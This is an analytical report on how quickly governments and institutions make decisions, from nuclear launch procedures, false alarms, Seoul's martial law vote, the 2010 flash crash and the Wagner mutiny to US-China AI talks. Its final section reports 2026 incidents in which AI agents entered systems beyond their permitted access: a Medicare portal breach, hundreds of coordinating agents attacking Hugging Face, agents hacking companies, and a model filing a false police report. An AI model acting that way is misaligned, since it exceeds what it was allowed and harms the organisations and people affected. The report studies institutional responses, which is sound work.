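Governments agreed to commission that report at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the first full edition appeared 14 months later, in January 2025. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the report recommends no policies and binds nobody, so it is far easier to agree on than a law. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

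### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans came mainly to discuss the technology's risks, while the Chinese seemed to treat the talks more as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two countries did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

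At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the AI talks, but they had not settled who would take part. An analysis from Fudan University noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues because they already met regularly. The dates were still undecided in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

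The first round took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. He left export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for such incidents and hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits. Trade negotiators were already meeting, so adding AI to their talks probably saved time.

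The US and Chinese governments gave the talks different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes Washington's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing's of an "AI Dialogue". The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's foreign ministry said only that Beijing "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept using its own. The two governments still reached a deal, and each could describe the talks in the language it used at home.

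The announcement left out nearly all the details the channel would need to work. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides had very little time, so they left the specifics for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary suggests that the two countries would need to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon to report them and what to do if a country fails to report one.

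Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different incidents to trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts than Chan's. Triolo added that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, so that their governments would know about them.

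EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November, 53 days after the White House announcement, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in August 1963, 71 days after signing the agreement to create it, so this delay is not especially long. But they had worked out the technical details before signing, and the hotline's users did not need to agree on what counted as a crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders can create "a channel rather than a process" if their agencies cannot evaluate models and set thresholds.

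Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. On the 20th, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how it would check compliance. The understanding covers more than the commitment Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments published the 2024 commitment, so it is easier to hold them to it.

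The second round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin still described it as upcoming three days before, and it is unclear whether it took place. Meanwhile, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that these restrictions and changing politics in Washington would test the truce.

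### Whether authoritarian members slow agreement

An authoritarian state should have an advantage in treaty negotiations because its government can change its delegation's mandate without consulting an opposition, and its legislature is unlikely to refuse ratification. The Soviet Union and the United States began negotiating over medium-range missiles in 1981 and made little progress for years. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, he dropped several Soviet demands and accepted foreign inspectors at missile sites, which his predecessors had resisted. The two countries signed a treaty in December 1987. The US Senate approved it less than six months later, so democratic ratification caused little delay in this case.

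The same concentration of power had caused the earlier stalemate. Nobody at home could make Gorbachev's predecessors change their position, so the other side had to wait for a new leader.

Systematic studies have looked mainly at commitments and ratification. Eric Neumayer found in 2002 that democracies sign and ratify more environmental treaties than other states. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries' climate policies between 1990 and 2004 and also found that democracies made stronger political commitments, but they found no clear effect of democracy on emissions. These results count against a general authoritarian advantage. But they don't show which governments lengthen the bargaining, and a state may ratify late because a treaty would cost it more.

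In the cases above, economic interests often divided states more clearly than political systems did. At Montreal, Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted deep cuts. The Soviet Union obtained an exception for factories already in its five-year plan. When a WHO committee voted on the pandemic agreement in May 2025, 124 countries supported it and none opposed it. The 11 that abstained included Russia and Iran but also Italy, Poland and the Netherlands. The United States had left the negotiations four months earlier, after a change of president. Talks on a treaty to limit plastic pollution failed to produce a text in August 2025. The opponents of production limits included Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States, all large oil producers.

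Outsiders can also see delays more easily in a democracy than in an authoritarian state. The American and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, and *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. Chinese officials may disagree about it just as much, but reporters have far less chance of finding out.

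## Decisions that states have made in minutes or hours

States that take years to agree on a treaty can make enormous decisions in minutes. The clearest example is the procedure for launching American nuclear weapons.

### The American launch procedure

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. If the president wants to respond before the missiles land, everyone involved has to do their part within that time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

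Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the steps.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | almost at once |
| Officers assess the warning and call the president | within minutes of the enemy launch |
| Radar confirms that missiles are in flight | about 10 minutes after the enemy launch |
| The president chooses a response | under 10 minutes |
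| The Pentagon sends the order to the crews | about 1 minute |
| Land-based missiles take off | as little as 2 minutes after crews get the order |
| Submarines are ready to fire | about 15 minutes after the order |

The U.S. president normally chooses from a short list of nuclear attacks that officers have planned in advance. The officers shortened the list after Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too complicated to use quickly, and a former military aide compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The order to the crews can be short, reportedly only about 150 characters, because they already know what to do.

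Preparing the list takes far longer than choosing from it. Officials set out the president's aims, and planners then select targets and match weapons to them while lawyers check that the options are legal. If the president wanted a strike that wasn't on the list, planners could design a small one fairly quickly, but they could not design one with hundreds of weapons and new aims during a crisis, partly because teams in three offices would have to review it.

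Speed also depends on having an obvious reason to act. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president asked for a strike when nothing was happening, he would first want to know why they were having the conversation. The steps for carrying out the order would be much the same, but officers would take time to ask questions and call in advisers. The law is also unclear on the limits of the president's authority to strike first outside a declared war, and officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order.

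Earlier presidents tried to save even more time through advance authorisation, or permission to act at once when a stated condition is met. Dwight Eisenhower let some commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him. Until 1968, standing orders also called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson changed these orders after all his advisers recommended it. The last formal permission of this kind seems to have ended in 1992. Kehler said officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

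The Soviet Union could have given its leader the same power without asking voters or a legislature, but it chose a slower procedure. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a warning would have led to a conference call that probably had to include the party leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command, which made a launch technically possible but did not order one. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

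Podvig explains this mainly by geography and military planning. Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough to give leaders much time, and the leaders expected enough of their own missiles to survive an attack. His evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, because few documents are available. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a launch based on warning data alone, though Podvig doubts the basic procedure has changed.

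### False alarms

A fast procedure leaves little time to check whether a warning is real. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that officers recognised the error within minutes, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. A faulty 46-cent chip had put the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros.

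During one of the alarms of this period, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at about three in the morning and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to 9 November 1979, when software for simulating a Soviet attack fed false data to live screens. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits a 3 a.m. call better, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m.

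Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to check detections of possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. Only four alarms led to a conference with more senior commanders, and none led to one that would have included the president. One of the four concerned a Soviet training launch in March 1980 whose possible path included the tip of Oregon. That conference ended after five minutes, according to Odom's White House memo *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

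Four such alarms in 18 months would amount to about 267 in a century. If a real surprise attack came once a century, fewer than one in 250 of these alarms would be real. A rule that launched missiles automatically at this stage would probably start a war by mistake. The rate of attack is only an assumption, but any plausible rate leads to a similar conclusion.

Checking reduces this risk but takes time. Before June 1980, the bomber force's duty officer had instructions to alert crews at any sign of a missile attack. After that, he usually had to compare two sources of data before alerting them. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack but questioned whether anyone could write one for every situation.

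Soviet satellites also produced a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when they reported several American missile launches. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided in less than five minutes that the report was wrong, "largely on a guess". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) praises his judgement but disputes popular accounts that he prevented a nuclear war. It argues that at least three higher levels of command still had to assess the alarm, and that nobody would have launched before a nuclear explosion. If that is right, the slow Soviet procedure offered more protection than Petrov's guess.

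Correcting a mistake can take longer than making it. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message cancelling it. Officials had a message prepared for an attack but not for a false alarm.

### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea's National Assembly showed in December 2024 that a large group can also decide quickly. At 10:23 p.m. on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in an unannounced television address. It was the country's first martial law since 1980 (CSIS, *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*, 2024). The constitution requires the cabinet to review such a declaration, but ministers had met for only about five minutes.

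The constitution also gave lawmakers a simple way to reverse the decision. The president must lift martial law if a majority of all members asks him to (Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*). So 151 of the 300 members had to get into one room and vote yes, without having to negotiate a new policy or decide who was in charge.

The lawmakers all knew where to meet. At 10:40 p.m. the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, urged them to gather at the National Assembly, and the leader of Yoon's own party joined the call to overturn martial law, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. These public appeals helped create common knowledge. A lawmaker who risked arrest by going could expect others to go too, because they had heard the same appeal and knew the same rule.

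Thousands of protesters gathered outside. Lawmakers pushed past police officers and soldiers while parliamentary staff barricaded the chamber, DW reports. The session opened at 1:01 a.m., and two minutes later lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to reverse Yoon's decision, 2 hours and 40 minutes after he announced it. Soldiers soon began to leave the building, according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*.

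The vote was unanimous, but the result was close, because there would have been no majority if soldiers had kept out 40 more lawmakers. Army commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. The rule worked partly because their troops hesitated to break it and did not carry out the order.

Yoon did not comply until 4:29 a.m., almost three and a half hours after the vote, although the constitution required him to. The Assembly took longer to impeach him. Its first attempt failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted a vote that required 200 members. A second attempt succeeded a week later, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, four months after he declared martial law.

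### A five-second pause in the stock market

A computer can carry out a rule even faster than a parliament can vote. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when an investment fund began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large companies. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth roughly $1.9 billion, and there were too few buyers.

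At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). They then began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). Most shares had recovered much of their loss by about 3 p.m.

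The exchange had set the rule for pausing trading beforehand, so nobody made that decision during those minutes. Its computers only had to detect that prices were about to move too far too quickly. The pause worked without anyone knowing who was selling or why.

Finding that out took much longer. Two federal regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In June, before the full findings were out, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

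The full report attributed the crash to a large sale by a single firm and found no manipulation. But in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, though experts still disagree about how much those orders contributed.

The pause covered only one futures contract, while buyers were also disappearing from the market for individual shares. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Prices might have recovered without the pause, although the timing suggests that it helped. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). A pause gives buyers time to return, but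 they may not want to if the bad news is real.

### The Wagner mutiny

On the evening of 23 June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin began a mutiny against Russia's military leaders. He ran Wagner, a mercenary company that had fought for Russia in Ukraine. By the next morning his men held the army's regional headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was soon driving towards Moscow. Prigozhin claimed it came within 200 km of the capital, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline* (2023), while Russia Matters reports that some men reached Kolomna, about 120 km away. About 24 hours after the mutiny began, he called it off under a deal that the ruler of Belarus had helped negotiate.

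The Russian state responded that day. Prosecutors opened a criminal case against Prigozhin, the authorities secured Moscow, and government forces reportedly fought Wagner around Rostov, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report Special Edition* (2023). Wagner shot down several military aircraft. Vladimir Putin called the mutiny "a stab in the back" on television that morning. Yet ground troops did little to stop the column, and within hours Putin had approved a deal that dropped the charges, according to The Irish Times' *Wagner revolt shows Putin's grip on power weakening* (2023).

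Observers disagree about why the troops held back. Ukrainian and European security officials told The Washington Post that Putin's security services had warned him of the mutiny at least two or three days in advance, but that he gave no orders for most of 24 June (The Moscow Times' *Putin Appeared Paralyzed in First Hours of Wagner Mutiny* (2023)). If so, Putin hesitated even though he had the information and nobody could veto his decision, which would count against the efficiency hypothesis.

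But the officials were anonymous, and Ukraine was at war with Russia. Putin said two days after the mutiny that he had given instructions from the start to avoid major bloodshed, so the restraint may have been deliberate. Also, much of the Russian army was in Ukraine, which left fewer troops near the road to Moscow.

Local commanders had their own reasons to wait. The Post's sources said many could not believe Prigozhin was acting without an agreement with the Kremlin. He had long enjoyed Putin's favour, and an officer who fired on Wagner might suffer for it if the two men made peace. Their public settlement that evening suggests this caution was reasonable. Unlike South Korean lawmakers, who could rely on a written rule, Russian officers had to guess what Putin wanted. Putin's settlement with Prigozhin, who died in a plane crash two months later, was quick partly because so few people had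 to accept it.

### What made fast decisions possible

The fastest decisions shared most of these advantages: someone already had permission to act, few people had to agree, the choice was close to yes or no, and the event requiring action was easy to recognise.

| Decision | Permission beforehand | Who had to agree | Choice | Trigger | Time from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear response | presidential authority and prepared plans | the president | a few planned strikes, or wait | missiles on warning screens | under 30 minutes |
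| Lifting martial law in Seoul | constitutional rule | 151 lawmakers | yes or no | televised declaration | 2 hours 40 minutes to the vote |
| Pause in futures trading | exchange rule | nobody at the time | automatic | expected price movement | almost immediate |
| Wagner mutiny | unclear for local commanders | Putin | fight, negotiate or wait | open revolt, but uncertain backing | about 24 hours to the deal |

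Some of the conditions matter more than others. In Seoul, many people had to decide, but they did so quickly because they wanted the same thing and had only one question to answer. In Russia, one man was the main decider, but he had several options and his subordinates did not know which he would choose. Soviet officials moved factories quickly in 1941 partly because the German invasion was as easy to recognise as a televised declaration.

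These short times also leave out the preparation, when governments did much of the work of reaching agreement. South Korea adopted its current constitution in 1987, and American planners work on strike options for years. In the late 1940s, the US bomber force expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, and by 1957 planners had cut this to two hours.

### Why unfamiliar threats are harder

Anyone who authorises action in advance, whether on missiles, share prices or an AI system, has to describe the danger that would trigger it. Too broad a description produces false alarms, and too narrow a one misses real cases, as when Wuhan's doctors could count only patients with a link to one seafood market. Officials facing an unfamiliar threat also tend to have several possible responses, and they may have to settle who is responsible before they can compare those responses.

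The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows that improvisation can work. The first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Less than an hour later, Ben Sliney, on his first day managing national air traffic operations, ordered all civilian aircraft in the country to land. Nobody had given such an order before, but controllers guided about 4,500 aircraft to safe landings. One person could give the order, pilots and controllers already knew how to land planes, and a mistaken order would mainly have cost money.

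Shooting down an airliner was a much harder decision. The 9/11 Commission found that permission to do so reached the regional air defence commanders at 10:31 a.m., 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed.

Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the attacks reflected a failure of imagination and too much comfort in planning for expected events. When he commanded US nuclear forces, he occasionally gave his staff exercises on situations their planning guidance did not cover. He wanted them to practise reacting when their plans were wrong, though he didn't expect them to find the right answer every time.

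## AI agents and government responses in 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. Most of these agents were in companies' internal tests. They count as AI actors because no human approved each step, but there is no sign that any worked against a government. Several incidents have exact dates, so we can compare how quickly the agents acted with how quickly companies and governments responded.

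### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking up figures on medicine spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This took about an hour at most, judging by the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 18 June | 0 |
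| OpenAI discovers it | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the site | 10 September | 84 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | 15 September | 89 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 93 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 23 September | 97 |
| Parliament holds a hearing | 6 October | 110 |

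The table dates the access by American time, as Stone (2026) does in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. It was already 19 June in Australia, and using that date would reduce the later figures by one day.

The site went offline 89 days after the access, and 84 of those days passed before OpenAI told the government. Services Australia, the agency that ran the site, could also have noticed the access from its activity logs, but nobody there seems to have done so. OpenAI found it while reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

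The 30 days between discovery and notice are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI also sent the warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Stone notes that the company had roughly 75 employees in Australia and had retained a lobbying firm there since July. Released emails show OpenAI's representatives coordinating announcements with ministers' offices and offering to talk by phone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, before the government received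 the email. Marles later said he did not know what Altman knew at the time.

After the email arrived, the agency took about five and a half days, including a weekend, to check the claim and take the site offline. Staff had rated the incident "low" in impact, and the minister's advisers didn't hear about it until the seventh day. On the ninth, one of them asked whether anyone had told the government's AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, because the agency had put checking and repairs first.

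The government took another four days to tell the public. Officials had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he ordered an urgent review led by his own department. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

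### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, went differently because the victim noticed it first. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, 9 to 11 days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. No government had taken a public step by then.

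As with the stock market crash of 2010, people stopped the attack well before they understood it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, published its investigation on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems.

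### Who noticed the other incidents

Outsiders uncovered some of the other cases. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, or about 280 a day, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). On 7 September, 67 days after the last edit, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report. It would not say when the report had arrived, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to the company and how much to the regulator.

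Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Anthropic disclosed in the autumn that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026)).

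Governments depended on these disclosures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that the EU had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Wiener's operator also learned too late that he should step in.

### What reporting deadlines would have changed

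Several laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. The table applies them to the Medicare case, as if each law had covered it.

| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Latest date for notice | Total days since access |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | 14 August | 57 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 26 August | 69 |
| EU AI Act | "without undue delay" | no fixed date | unclear |
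| What OpenAI did | 30 days | 10 September | 84 |

California also has a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this incident posed no such risk. Even the 72-hour rule would have removed only 27 of the 84 days, because the clock starts when the company discovers the incident. A company that rarely checks its logs could meet every deadline and still report months after the event. Requiring companies to monitor agents while they run might therefore save more time than shortening the deadline.

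The reporting deadlines probably did not apply anyway. Fischer and Presta explain that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident so narrowly that no breakout so far has clearly qualified. The EU's definition covers outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's guidance lists cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. State laws would also have sent the first report to American officials, not to the Australian agency that needed to fix its website.

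OpenAI set its own deadlines in a reporting framework published on 16 September. It promised to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which Tom's Hardware found only a promise of an initial notice "as soon as possible". There is a good reason not to publicise a weakness before its owner has fixed it, but it does not justify a delay in telling the owner privately, which is what angered Australia.

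### Official steps from August to December

The next table counts from 16 July, when Hugging Face made the attack public, and shows what each step required of the companies.

| Date | Official step | Days | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August | The EU sends its first formal requests about model safety | 44 | answer accurately |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | 75 | nothing they had not volunteered for |
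| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | 80 | nothing at first |
| 14 October | The US Federal Trade Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 90 | supply them |
| 6 November | The EU asks the same two companies about specific incidents | 113 | answer |
| 10 November | Two members of Congress introduce a bill for mandatory model reviews | 117 | nothing unless it passes |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates under the accord | 140 | nothing the law requires |

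In each binding step in this table, officials used existing laws to demand information. None of these steps changed what an AI company may let its agents do.

### The United States

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed its own inquiry, which Axios reported had been under way for weeks. The FTC's demands of 14 October ran to more than 50 pages for each company, and on 26 October it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. As of early November, it had accused neither company of breaking the law, according to Infobae.

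The accord of 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet the January deadline, the standards will be in place within 124 days of the signing. That would be faster than almost any law, but nobody can fine a company that misses the deadline.

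The director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman lead the task force, which Trump called the "Super Intelligence Force" to match his new name for AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*), so its report is due around the start of February.

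Its most forceful step was to order all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Axios as cited by Infobae. It is unclear how much legal force this order has. On 12 November the task force was still discussing national standards for such reports (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*), and at the end of November Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

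The Justice Department created a task force of its own in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it 23 days later. Its job is to coordinate the department's work on AI, including prosecuting people who misuse the technology (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

Congress moved more slowly. Committees passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill of 10 November would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before its release, and this period could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. A slow agency would therefore lose its veto.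 This would protect companies from delay, but an overloaded reviewer might let a dangerous model through.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts strong pressure for new laws but uncertain timing, since Trump can still veto them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' powers. Chinese ministries protect their powers in a similar way when they draft laws.

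### The European Union

The EU had an advantage because its AI Act, adopted two years earlier, gave the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information 27 days later. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as legally binding and a preliminary step to formal proceedings. Companies that give false or incomplete answers risk a fine.

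The EU had apparently not yet opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic in October, although several news reports, including Constantin's (2026) *'AI must remain under human direction'*, said it had. The requests they described covered safety, outside testing and monitoring, the same subjects as the August requests, and on 9 November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. All the companies had answered the August requests, but the Commission lacked a full picture and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). A month later it was planning to start proceedings against both, possibly before the end of December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026).

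The companies may challenge the Commission's authority. The AI Act generally exempts models that developers are still testing, so some lawyers think it does not cover these incidents. A Commission official replied that the act applies once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If a court has to settle this, a ruling could take years.

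The EU also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, under a binding rule that took effect on 2 December (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Legislators had agreed on the ban before most of the agent incidents became public, and it addresses a different danger.

### Britain, South Korea and China

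South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, while Britain had no such law and relied on a government institute that tests models with developers' cooperation. Both arrangements predate the summer's incidents, so they can't show how fast either government responds to this kind of danger.

China agreed with the United States in September to create a channel for AI incidents, and its government said in November that it would speed up its long-delayed AI law. Neither step set binding rules for agents. Chinese regulators could probably issue such rules within months, as they did for chatbots in 2023, if the leadership decided agents were a threat.

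### Was this punctuated change?

In mid-September, senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes as an unusual moment of agreement. The accord, the public confirmation of the FTC's inquiry and the task force all followed within three weeks. The first incidents dated from the spring, so attention surged suddenly after a delay, which fits punctuated equilibrium theory.

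Policy had not jumped by early December. Laws need more agreement than letters or task forces do, so we expect them to follow much later, if at all. A burst of binding laws in 2027 would look like such a jump. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules would not count towards it, since both states had already passed them.

The autumn is also too short to test the theory with a measure such as L-kurtosis. It included a national election, which would have raised politicians' interest in AI even without the breakouts. On Edelman's view, the accord might also reassure the public and so weaken demand for a law. The companies' progress by the end of January will provide some evidence of whether the accord is more than a symbol.

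### Accidents are not opponents

Institutions took this long to deal with mostly harmless test accidents. Australian officials found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, so they had less reason to hurry than they would after an attack on a hospital. Noticing the accidents took most of that time. A more harmful incident would have been easier to notice and might also have led to a faster response.

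The agents in the German wiki identified themselves as OpenAI systems, and OpenAI had records of what the Medicare agent did. An agent that was trying to avoid a government might take longer to find. People disagree even about how far these systems acted on their own. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the logs showed them following instructions, according to Infobae. An agent can follow its instructions and still take steps that nobody approved, but that is very different from planning to evade a government.

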